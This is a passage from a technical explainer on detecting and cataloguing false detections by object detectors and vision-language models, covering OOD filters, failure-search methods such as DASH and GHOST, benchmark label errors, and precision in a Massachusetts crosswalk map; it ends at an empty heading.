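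An OOD filter only needs to reject wrong detections, but many open-set detectors also try to locate unknown objects and label them "unknown", so they need different measures. The absolute open-set error counts the unknown objects that a detector reports as a known class, and wilderness impact relates that count to all detections of known classes. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown. *FindMeIfYouCan* adds a normalised open-set error, which divides the absolute error by the number of labelled unknown objects. If a detector reports 30 of 200 unknown objects as known classes, the normalised error is 0.15.

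All these measures require an annotated box around each unknown object. Annotators don't normally label shadows, so a shadow falsely detected as a crosswalk would not add to the open-set error.

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that most later filters are tested on. Its detectors are trained on either PASCAL VOC or BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The unfamiliar images come from COCO and Open Images, and Du and colleagues checked by hand that none contained an object from the training classes. The benchmark counts every detection on these images as unfamiliar and every detection on the ordinary test images as familiar.

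VOS trains detectors without any unfamiliar images by generating artificial outliers as lists of features. It models the features of each class as a bell-shaped distribution and picks random points from the low-probability edge. Training then pushes the energy of real objects below zero and the energy of the outliers above it. With PASCAL VOC as the familiar set and COCO as the unfamiliar one, FPR95 was 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary energy score and 71.0% for MSP. Accuracy on known classes did not fall.

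In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues left the detector unchanged and trained a small extra network on features from four of its inner layers. This network learned to separate ordinary training images from copies with small adversarial changes, which stood in for unfamiliar objects. With PASCAL VOC and Open Images, SAFE had an FPR95 of 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for VOS. It could still fail when an unfamiliar object had features similar to a known class, and it accepted an aeroplane that the detector had labelled as a truck or car.

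### PLUM

The Mahalanobis distance did badly in early tests on PASCAL VOC, with an AUROC of less than 60%. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, argue that these tests used features from the wrong layer and compared boxes that should not be compared. Their method, PLUM, needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Take the features inside the box from the last layer before those built only for the known classes. In the Faster R-CNN they used, that layer has 2,048 features at each position. PLUM averages them over a 7 by 7 grid and scales the resulting list to a length of 1.
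2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The averages come from the detector's own detections on its training images.
3. Assign the box to one of eight groups, according to its size (four levels) and whether it touches the edge of the image. Within each group, subtract any remaining trend with size.
4. Compare the box with n reference detections from the same group, taken from other training images:

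u = (1 + number of reference boxes that fit equally badly or worse) / (n + 1)

5. Reject the detection if u is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

In one example, the detector reported a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the detection a rank of 0.002, the rank a box would get if only one of 999 reference boxes fitted as badly. A real horse got a rank of 0.92, but PLUM also accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

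#### Why the groups and the layer matter

Lee and colleagues use an artificial example to show why detections need to be grouped, here by box size. Familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unfamiliar objects lie 2 farther out in both. All distances have a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar boxes falls at 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small familiar boxes and almost none of the large boxes, familiar or unfamiliar. AUROC is 71% when all boxes are compared together and 92% when each is compared only with others of the same size.

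The effect on real images was similar. For the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, ranking all boxes together gave an average AUROC of 74.2%. Ranking them in groups and removing the size trend raised it to 93.0%.

The choice of layer mattered even more. With the same grouping, AUROC was 82.3% one stage further into the network, but 60.2% and 65.0% in the two layers just before the class scores. A network can learn to separate horses from the other 19 classes without encoding neck length, so information that would identify a giraffe may be lost before the network computes the confidence. Details that separate shadow from paint could be lost in the same way.

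The table shows Lee and colleagues' results as AUROC followed by FPR95, both in per cent. Each column heading lists the familiar set first, then the unfamiliar one.

| Test | VOC, COCO | VOC, Open Images | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Energy | 83.6 / 57.4 | 82.6 / 59.7 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
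| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, but with PASCAL VOC and COCO it lets through 44.2% of the unfamiliar detections. On a different detector, Deformable DETR, PLUM has the highest AUROC in three of the four pairings, and SAFE has the highest in the fourth.

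#### The false-alarm guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove that if the test rejects boxes with a rank of 0.05 or less, it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the known objects (such as real horses) in each group. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only that the new box is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the lowest 5% is then at most 5%.

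Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new box among the reference boxes would not change the odds. It doesn't hold exactly for PLUM, because the reference boxes come from images that the detector trained on and boxes from the same photograph are not independent. In practice the error was small. At the 5% level, PLUM rejected between 0.8% and 7.5% of familiar boxes on PASCAL VOC, depending on the group, and between 2.6% and 5.8% on BDD100K. When the same distances were ranked without groups, the test rejected 20.1% of familiar boxes in the worst group on PASCAL VOC and 36.6% on BDD100K.

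Moving a crosswalk detector to another city could violate the condition much more severely. If the new city has darker asphalt or narrower stripes, the test might reject far more than 5% of the real crosswalks there. Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how many shadows pass the test.

#### Testing empty boxes

The familiar and unfamiliar images in the benchmark come from different collections, so a filter can score well by recognising a collection's photographic style. To check for this, Lee and colleagues placed a box of the same size as each detection elsewhere in the image, where it overlapped no detection. They then measured how well the filter separated the background boxes in familiar images from those in unfamiliar images. A filter that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% here, which is chance level.

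PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50% in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, PASCAL VOC and Open Images, it reached 73.5%, so part of its 94.5% in that pairing may come from differences between the collections. SAFE was up to 44 points away from 50%. When Lee and colleagues took both the familiar and unfamiliar objects from COCO, SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, while PLUM's changed by less than one. Much of SAFE's apparent success seems to come from telling the collections apart.

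The check doesn't show whether PLUM would reject a false detection on empty ground. It compares one set of background boxes with another, never with boxes around real objects. The boxes are also in random places where the detector reported nothing, so they don't include false detections such as a striped shadow.

### Known objects among the "unknown" ones

The benchmark also contains mistakes. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested SAM 3) used a detector that recognises more than 500 classes to examine the benchmark's 1,852 Open Images photographs. They found known objects in 104 of them, despite the earlier check by hand. These were only 5.6% of the photographs, but the 220 known objects in them made up 12.75% of the PASCAL VOC model's detections and 13.77% of the BDD100K model's.

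If one of these photographs contains a car, a detector that reports the car is right, but the benchmark counts the detection as an error unless the filter rejects it. According to Wu and colleagues, such cases raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K. These figures are estimates because the detector that found the mislabelled objects can also make mistakes. The cases in *FindMeIfYouCan* include dining tables where annotators had labelled only the cutlery and food.

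Conversely, Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the familiar images in the BDD100K test set and 8.7% of those from PASCAL VOC contain objects outside the training classes, such as penguins and camels. If a detector reports a camel as a horse and the filter correctly rejects it, the benchmark counts this as wrongly rejecting a familiar object. To keep 95% of "familiar" detections, the researcher then has to loosen the filter's threshold, which lets more unfamiliar objects through.

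Unusual members of a known class have a similar effect. PASCAL VOC includes birds with such odd shapes or colours that they fit the training classes worse than many unfamiliar objects do. Removing such outliers reduced one filter's FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7%. A crosswalk filter would face the same difficulty with worn or artistically painted crosswalks, which its developer couldn't exclude once the filter was in use.

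### Fine-tuning on similar objects

Wu and colleagues argue that filters alone are not enough and that developers should also change what the detector reports. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them. The photographs come from an existing collection, Caltech 256, although the paper describes the set as "synthesized". They used a language model to suggest categories and an open-vocabulary detector to remove images that contained a known class.

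They then trained a YOLOv10 detector for another 20 rounds on its original training images and the new ones, treating everything in the new ones as background:

total loss = (loss on the original images) + λ × (loss on the similar objects)

The number λ sets how much the new images count. The method resembles hard-negative mining, except that a person or program picks the images because they look like the known classes, not because the detector has already failed on them.

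Wu and colleagues assembled two new test sets of 1,000 images each. One has objects similar to the known classes, and the other has very different objects and some backgrounds with no recognisable object. Any detection on these images should be false. The table gives the total number of false detections across both sets. The KNN filter measures how far a detection is from the nearest training examples in the detector's feature space.

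| Detector and training set | Original | With filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
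| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

Wu and colleagues report a 91% reduction for YOLO on BDD100K with fine-tuning and the filter combined. Fine-tuning alone achieved 84%, and the filter alone 46%.

Fine-tuning lowered the YOLO detector's average precision on ordinary BDD100K images by about one percentage point. Results for small and partly hidden objects were already poor and hardly changed. These figures don't include the effect of the filter, which would also remove about 5% of detections of familiar objects if its threshold were set by the usual 95% rule.

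Extra images that are closer to the known classes can reduce false detections but slightly lower average precision. When Wu and colleagues picked the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the known classes, the detector made 203 false detections and had an average precision of 24.6%. With the most distant of the candidate categories, it made 334 false detections and had an average precision of 25.2%. For crosswalks, photographs of hatching and railing shadows would probably remove the most false detections, but also carry the greatest risk of making the detector miss faded crosswalks.

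Developers can also fine-tune a detector to reduce a known error. A detector trained on BDD100K reported horses as pedestrians, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 photographs of horses. False pedestrian detections in other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to about 300. In a related test, fine-tuning on 64 photographs removed more than 60% of the false detections, and using 200 removed more than 80%. Adding more photographs after that helped little.

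The errors that remained after both fine-tuning and filtering are of familiar types. Two involved look-alikes, a white tiger cub detected as a cat and a plant with a bird-like outline detected as a bird. A monkey on grass was also detected as a bird, and an offshore drilling platform as a boat, probably because of their surroundings.

### Would these tests reject a shadow?

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report separate results for shadows or road markings. The closest cases are the backgrounds without objects in Wu and colleagues' test set, but the published counts combine them with unfamiliar objects.

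Results will probably be worse on shadows than on giraffes, because training images often contain shadows even when they contain no giraffes. *FindMeIfYouCan* also found that detectors confuse unfamiliar objects with known classes more often when the two look alike, and a railing shadow looks a lot like a crosswalk. The zebra and the tiger cub passed the filters because they also looked like known classes.

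The standard benchmark would not reveal the weakness, because if a detector reports a shadow as a known object in one of the ordinary test images, the benchmark counts that detection as familiar. A filter that rejects it gets a worse score. PLUM has a related problem because it computes its class averages and reference ranks from everything the detector reports on its training images, without checking the labels. If the detector often reported shadows as crosswalks in those images, PLUM's reference data for crosswalks would include shadows.

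Lee and colleagues' comparison of layers suggests that a filter could work on some shadows, because the earlier layers may still distinguish dark bars on asphalt from white paint even if the final confidence doesn't reflect the difference. Fine-tuning has a better chance, because it needs only enough examples labelled as background, even if shadows aren't unfamiliar to the model. The horse experiment suggests that a few hundred might be a reasonable start. Shadows may need more, though, because a shadow may differ from a crosswalk only in brightness and surroundings, while a horse differs from a pedestrian in shape and size.

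A direct test would take real crosswalks and false detections on shadows from the same aerial photographs, so that a filter couldn't succeed by recognising which collection an image came from. The developer would then compare the number of shadows removed with the number of crosswalks lost. Suppose a detector returns 900 real crosswalks and 100 shadows, and a filter keeps 95% of the crosswalks, losing 45. If 44% of the shadows pass, as unfamiliar objects did in PLUM's hardest pairing, the filter removes 56 shadows and precision rises from 90% to 95%. If 80% pass, it removes only 20 shadows and still loses 45 crosswalks.

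## Searching for failures and cataloguing them

A developer who wants to test a filter on striped shadows, or fine-tune a detector on them, first has to find shadows that the detector mistakes for crosswalks. The developer can do this by running the detector over a large collection of images and looking for high-confidence detections that are wrong. Waiting for users to report these errors is slow, and a list written from memory leaves out the ones nobody expects.

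### The basic search

The search usually has five steps:

1. Run the detector on a large collection of unlabelled images.
2. Sort the images by their most confident detection.
3. Remove the images that do contain the target.
4. Group the rest by appearance.
5. Have people label a sample from each group.

Searching for failures starts like hard-negative mining, but its purpose is to learn what kinds of errors the detector makes, whether or not anyone retrains it.

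Aerial photographs often overlap, so one car park mistaken for the target may appear in four of them and look like four separate errors. Sorting by confidence puts the most confident errors first, but someone who stops after a few hundred images may never see a common error that scores 0.6.

The third step is the hardest. Half a million images are too many to check by hand, so developers use a map or a second model to remove the images that contain real crosswalks. Suppose 1,000 images score above the threshold, 900 with a crosswalk and 100 without. The second model detects 98% of the real crosswalks, but it also detects a crosswalk in 60 of the 100 images without one. Removing every image in which it detects a crosswalk leaves 40 errors and 18 real crosswalks. Nearly a third of the remaining 58 images are therefore correct detections, and the 60 errors removed by mistake probably include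 the most convincing look-alikes.

A program that groups whole images by appearance may put all the car parks together, even if shadows caused some of the errors and hatching caused others. Grouping only the contents of the boxes avoids this, but leaves out context such as a nearby junction. Labelers need a definition of "crosswalk" that covers cases like the chalk one in Charlottesville, and a large enough view to tell a shadow from worn paint. They should answer before they see the detector's confidence, which might influence them.

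### DASH

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automated this search for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. It searched ReLAION-5B, a vast collection of web images, for real images in which a model wrongly answers that an object is present. The search covered 380 kinds of object, including 100 from Spurious ImageNet.

To find promising images, they first asked a language model, Llama 3.1, to write 50 descriptions for each object. Each had to describe a scene that might mislead a model, without mentioning the object or any of its parts. This variant, DASH-LLM, can find only associations that the language model thinks of. A second variant, DASH-OPT, has an image generator turn the same descriptions into pictures, then adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise

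loss = −log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object))

Here p(yes) is the vision-language model's probability of answering "yes", and p(object) is the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2's confidence that the picture contains the object. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(object) is 0.05, the loss is 0.16. If the generator draws the object and p(object) rises to 0.9, the loss is 2.41. The adjustments therefore favour pictures that mislead the model without showing the object.

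The generated pictures serve only as search queries. For each description or picture, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, for a total of 1,000 per object. It keeps an image if the vision-language model answers "yes" and OWLv2's confidence is below 0.1. To check that the error recurs, it then retrieves 50 images similar to each image it kept, leaves out near-duplicates and applies the same two tests. Finally, it merges similar groups into clusters.

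| Model searched | Images (clusters) from text queries | Images (clusters) from optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 (1,892) | 221,700 (3,895) |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 (3,632) | 252,000 (4,632) |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 (2,001) | 133,800 (3,229) |

Together these make about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, although an image that turned up in several searches may count more than once.

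Many clusters from the text queries have an obvious explanation. PaliGemma falsely detected a fireboat in pictures of water cannons, and a cello in pictures of sheet music. The optimised pictures led to stranger clusters. For "dam", the text queries led to four clusters of waterfalls and other water, while the optimised pictures led to ten, which also included cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. PaliGemma also falsely detected a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

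#### How many of the images contain the object

Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images for each of the 380 objects, all from the DASH-OPT search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of these images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that might belong to a coffee table. If the 5.2% rate holds for the whole search, about 11,500 of its 221,700 images are not errors. This estimate is rough because the check weighted every object equally, regardless of how many images the search found for it.

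The same check on POPE, a standard test that asks whether objects appear in COCO photographs, covered 137 "yes" answers from PaliGemma that POPE counted as wrong. The object was present in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. The automatic search's labels were therefore more reliable than the labels for POPE's apparent errors, which were based on human annotations.

The strict filter discards every image in which OWLv2 makes the same mistake as the model, so the clusters contain only errors that at least one good detector avoids. If OWLv2 gave a railing shadow a confidence of 0.15 for "crosswalk", the program would drop the image. Someone searching for a crosswalk detector's errors needs a check that doesn't depend on seeing stripes, such as the laser scans of road paint from Venserpolder.

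#### Other models and fine-tuning

Augustin and colleagues then showed the images to models that the search had not targeted. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" when asked about an absent object, averaged over the searches, and how often it answered "yes" about objects that were present in ordinary test photographs. For each of the three targeted models, the average excludes the images found with that model.

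| Model | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models differ only in the component that processes the image. The one with SigLIP answered "yes" less often when asked about absent objects, but also when asked about present ones, so part of its advantage comes from answering "yes" less often overall. Qwen2-VL avoided far more of the errors and still recognised 85% of the present objects. Making its language component ten times larger barely changed the result. These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but many of the errors occurred in more than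 one model.

The researchers built a smaller test, DASH-B, from images that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. It contains 1,341 images, covering 70 kinds of object, in which two people confirmed that the object was absent, and the same number of images that contain the objects. GPT-4o-mini, the best of four models not used to select the images, correctly answered "no" to 76.7% of the questions about absent objects. The other three scored between 40.9% and 60.1%, although they correctly answered at least 94.9% of such questions in the POPE benchmark.

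Fine-tuning PaliGemma on the search results raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. For each object, the researchers used 200 images from the search, with "no" as the answer, and 400 images that contained the object, with "yes" as the answer. Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and captions and answers to other questions also got slightly worse. The training set excluded the DASH-B images but may have included others from the same clusters. If it did, the gain would be smaller on kinds of error that the search had not found.

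### GHOST

A search can find only errors that existing photographs trigger. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) generates misleading images instead. It starts with a COCO photograph that doesn't contain the object and for which the model correctly answers "no" when asked whether the object is present. It represents the photograph by its features in CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and adjusts those features to raise the probability of "yes". Two penalties keep the features close to those of the original photograph and away from descriptions of the object. An image generator turns the adjusted features into a new version of the photograph, and OWLv2 checks it for the object. In one example, the stem of a banana comes to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models report a knife.

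GHOST worked on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (29.9%) for Qwen2.5-VL, and on 28.1% and 32.4% for two other models. The paper compares these rates with a success rate of about 0.1% for DASH on 118,000 COCO photographs, but the two methods' rates measure different things. GHOST's rate is the share of photographs that someone can alter until the model fails. DASH has to find photographs that make the model fail without being altered, and Augustin and colleagues designed it for a much larger collection.

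Forty people also judged a sample of the generated images. For those made with Qwen2.5-VL, people said the object was visible in 13.7% of their answers. Some of these answers may have been careless, since people also missed the object in 8.8% of answers about control images that showed it. But an altered banana stem may look enough like a knife that people disagree about whether a knife is absent.

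To check that the results didn't depend on OWLv2's blind spots, the researchers repeated the test with three more detectors, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOv8. They discarded an image if any of the four gave the object a confidence of 0.5 or more. The method still succeeded for 322 of 1,419 photographs, or 22.7%. The drop from 29.9% doesn't measure the effect of the extra detectors, because this test covered only five of the ten kinds of object and success varied by object, from 15% for clocks to 29% for suitcases. The remaining images had all misled a vision-language model but none of the detectors, so they are a poor guide to what misleads detectors.

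Other models often failed on the same images. Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also led GPT-4o to answer "yes" incorrectly 66.5% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on generated images raised its POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2. However, Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose the training configuration with the best POPE score from several they tried, so the true gain is probably smaller.

A similar method could generate any number of car parks with misleading shadows and show which details raise a crosswalk detector's score, but it couldn't show that any real car park looks like the generated ones.

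### Catalogues selected against one model

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O, an early catalogue of confident errors by image classifiers. They removed every image in the usual 1,000 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, then kept the remaining images that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. From these, they picked 2,000 clear images by hand.

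The test mixed these images with ordinary ones and measured how well a classifier's low confidence picked out the unfamiliar images. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing scores 16.67%, because one image in six is unfamiliar. A newly trained ResNet-50 did slightly worse, at 16.2%. This is weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar images in general, because the set includes only images that another ResNet-50 was confident about. A deeper version, ResNet-152, scored 18.0%, and DeiT-base, which has a different design, scored 24.8%. All of these scores are poor, so the classifiers share many weaknesses.

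A companion set, ImageNet-A, contains objects from the known classes that classifiers fail to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies for it. They removed those that ResNet-50 classifiers recognised, even weakly, which left 8,925. They then limited repeated confusions between the same two classes, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of these. The finished set does not record the tens of thousands of dragonflies that the classifiers recognised.

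Choosing test images by one detector's errors can distort comparisons with other detectors. Suppose two crosswalk detectors each make errors on 1,000 of 100,000 images without crosswalks, with 300 images in common. On a catalogue of the first detector's 1,000 errors, the first detector fails on every image and the second on only 30%, so the second looks more than three times as good, although both have an error rate of 1% on the full set. Retraining the first detector from different random weights could also appear to fix hundreds of errors when it has only replaced them with errors on images outside the catalogue.

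#### Natural Adversarial Objects

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) made a similar catalogue for detectors in *Natural Adversarial Objects*. They ran EfficientDet-D7, trained on COCO, on about 1.9 million Open Images photographs. In 43,860 of them, at least one box with a confidence above 0.8 either matched no labelled object or gave one the wrong class. Annotators then removed cases where the original label was wrong, or where the object was blurred, partly hidden or only a picture of the object. This left 7,934 images, or 18.1%.

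The remaining errors include a shark detected as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. The table gives mean average precision (AP averaged over classes) on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 74.5% |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 70% |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 71% |
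| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 72% |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36.3% |

D7's score fell the most, by 74.5%, as expected for the detector that selected the images. It even did worse than the smaller D4, which it beats on COCO. But selection can't explain the whole gap between D7's fall and Faster R-CNN's 36.3%, because Faster R-CNN started with a much lower score and had less room to fall. RetinaNet had no part in the selection and its score still fell by 72%, so most of these images are hard for other detectors too.

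Lau and colleagues also used the collection to investigate what caused the errors. Confidence hardly changed when they replaced the background around an object with a new scene, such as a beach or a forest. It fell only modestly when they swapped patches inside the box until the object's shape was barely recognisable, and the detectors still labelled the shark an aeroplane. These detectors apparently relied on texture and small parts, and ignored the water that should have ruled out an aeroplane.

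Newer models still have trouble with the classifier sets. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested methods for recognising when a vision-language model has misclassified an image, and all of them did much worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The published comparison on Natural Adversarial Objects covers seven detectors, all from 2021 or earlier, so its scores don't show how current detectors perform.

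### Snow on Sunset Boulevard

The Getty, an arts institution in Los Angeles, found a large group of errors by accident. It had digitised photographs of Sunset Boulevard that the artist Ed Ruscha took between 1965 and 2007, and ran about 65,000 of them through Cloud Vision, a Google product that tags images with what they seem to show. Cloud Vision tagged more than a thousand of them "snow". Snow is extremely rare in Los Angeles, but staff could not rule it out at first, because nobody had looked at all the photographs.

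A single street photograph mistakenly tagged "snow" gives little idea of what went wrong, but with a thousand, a reader can look for shared features, such as glare on the road or a white sky. The Getty's article suggests that a system might lean towards reporting snow because self-driving cars are a major use of such software, and missing real snow would be dangerous for them. A reader can't test that theory from the photographs, because it concerns how Google built and tuned the product.

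Testing whether glare causes the false "snow" tags requires photographs that did not get the tag. If 80% of the tagged photographs show glare on the road and 80% of the others do too, glare doesn't explain the errors. But if only 5% of the others do, glare is a plausible cause, which someone could test by darkening the road in some of the photographs and running the software again. A collection that contains only errors doesn't allow this comparison, so it is worth keeping some similar images that the detector got right.

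The Getty also checked a small subset of the tags by hand and found that about 80% were accurate. That figure covers all kinds of tags, so it doesn't show how many of the "snow" tags were wrong.

### A catalogue entry for a crosswalk detector

A folder of false detections is of little use a year later if nobody recorded which detector made them. The invented entry below has the information a later reader would need.

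| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Image | Tile 0417 of a 2025 aerial survey, 8 cm per pixel, with the coordinates of the box |
| Model version | Crosswalk detector 2.3 |
| Confidence | 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.50 |
| Kind of error | Look-alike: shadow of a railing in a car park |
| Definition of the target | Painted stripes where pedestrians cross, official or not |
| Who judged it | Two annotators, separately, using the aerial image and a street-level photograph; both found no crosswalk |
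| How it was found | Search of 40,000 car park images sorted by confidence; 12th in the list, in a group of 31 similar shadows |

The threshold matters because this detection would disappear at 0.95. The kind of error is partly a guess about the cause, so it should stay provisional until someone has edited the image and rerun the detector. If version 2.4 no longer makes the error, the developer should add the new score to the entry and keep the old one, so that developers can see from the entry whether the error returns in version 2.5.

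The catalogue also needs a version number, because researchers citing different versions can correctly report different results. A workshop abstract for *Natural Adversarial Objects* lists 7,936 images and 13,604 objects, and reports a 68.3% drop in performance for EfficientDet-D7. The full paper lists 7,934 images and 9,943 objects, and reports a 74.5% drop.

### Catalogues and random samples

The field that records how each error was found keeps readers from treating the catalogue as a representative survey. If 180 of a catalogue's 300 entries are shadows, shadows don't necessarily cause 60% of the detector's errors, because the developer may have searched mostly in car parks. The entries also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the catalogue omits images the detector handled correctly.

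A random sample can give an error rate, but it can easily miss rare errors. If railing shadows cause a false detection in one of every 20,000 images, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including one. A search through 500,000 images would find about 25, enough to recognise the pattern and start collecting training examples. If the retrained detector then gets all 25 right, it has learned to handle those shadows, but only a new random sample can show whether it makes fewer errors across the city.

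## Measuring false detections in crosswalk maps

Checking a random sample of entries in a finished crosswalk map can show how many are wrong. That number depends on how often the detector reports a crosswalk where there is none and on how much ground without crosswalks it examines, which in a city or state map is nearly all of the ground.

### Prevalence

Suppose a developer cuts a region's aerial photographs into 1,000,000 tiles, of which 10,000 contain a crosswalk. The prevalence is 1%. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it reports a crosswalk in 1% of the tiles that have none. It correctly flags 9,500 tiles and wrongly flags 9,900 (1% of 990,000). Its precision is 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%, so about half of the map is wrong. The general formula is

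precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table gives the precision for the same recall of 95% at other values.

| Prevalence | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

Within each column, the detector has the same error rates in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of images with and without crosswalks may measure a precision of 99%, but if only 1% of the mapped images contain crosswalks, half of the detections on the map will be false. GPT-4o's best precision in Oxford, Ohio, 96%, also came from a balanced set. With the same error rates at a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be 20%.

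Finding every crosswalk would raise the example detector's precision only from 49% to 50%. Leaving out ground that can't contain a crosswalk helps much more. If a road map lets the developer skip 800,000 of the empty tiles, the detector makes about 1,900 false detections instead of 9,900, and precision rises to 83%. This assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same near roads as elsewhere.

### Why pixel accuracy hides false detections

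Some models label every pixel as crosswalk or background instead of drawing boxes. *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Crosswalk Detection across Massachusetts* (Apostolov, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes one used to map crosswalks across the whole state. Its pixel accuracy was 99.95% on five aerial photographs that it had not trained on.

Each photograph covers 1.5 by 1.5 km, according to the dimensions in *CrosswalkNet*, which used the same imagery. The five photographs together cover 11.25 square kilometres, and their 666 crosswalks cover about 27,500 square metres, or 0.24% of that area. A model that never marked a crosswalk would therefore have an accuracy of 99.76%, only 0.24 percentage points below a perfect score.

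Precision and recall by area are more informative. They were 95.76% and 83.35%, so the model found about 22,900 square metres of crosswalk, missed 4,600 and wrongly marked 1,000. The wrongly marked area is only 0.009% of the ground, but that is about 200 square metres per photograph. At that rate, the model would wrongly mark 2 million square metres across the state's 10,000 or so photographs, compared with a total of 4.54 million square metres in all the polygons detected for 2021.

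The true amount is probably lower, because woods and lakes have fewer stripes than towns do. But crosswalks covered about twelve times as large a share of the ground in the five test photographs as the detected polygons did across the state, so the precision of 95.76% can't represent the whole state.

Area is also a poor measure of the number of errors. One railing shadow of 40 square metres mistaken for a crosswalk adds as much false area as slightly ragged edges around fifty real crosswalks. If the model finds only the unfaded half of a crosswalk, recall by area falls even though a map user would count the crosswalk as found.

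### The Massachusetts inventory

The Massachusetts Department of Transportation (MassDOT) had statistical models of the risk to pedestrians but no complete list of the state's crosswalks. Apostolov and colleagues annotated 44 aerial photographs, trained the crosswalk-detection model on most of them and ran it on the state's imagery from 2019 and 2021. A program then turned each patch of crosswalk pixels into a polygon. The researchers estimate that finding the crosswalks by eye would have taken almost two years of working time.

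The model produced 179,538 polygons for 2021. The researchers discarded 91,098 as false positives and kept 88,440 as true positives. For 2019, they discarded 80,567 and kept 83,380. These labels came from a set of rules, and nobody looked at most of the polygons:

1. Discard any polygon smaller than 20 square metres.
2. Keep any polygon that lies at least partly within 30 metres of an intersection, as an "intersection" crosswalk.
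3. Keep any other polygon that crosses a road and has at least 8 metres of that stretch of road on each side, as a "midblock" crosswalk.
4. Keep any remaining polygon within 8 or 10 metres of a road, depending on the type of road, as a "driveway" crosswalk.
5. Discard the rest.

The researchers also left out private roads and roads that a town had not officially accepted, as far as the road data allowed.

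#### What the rules got wrong

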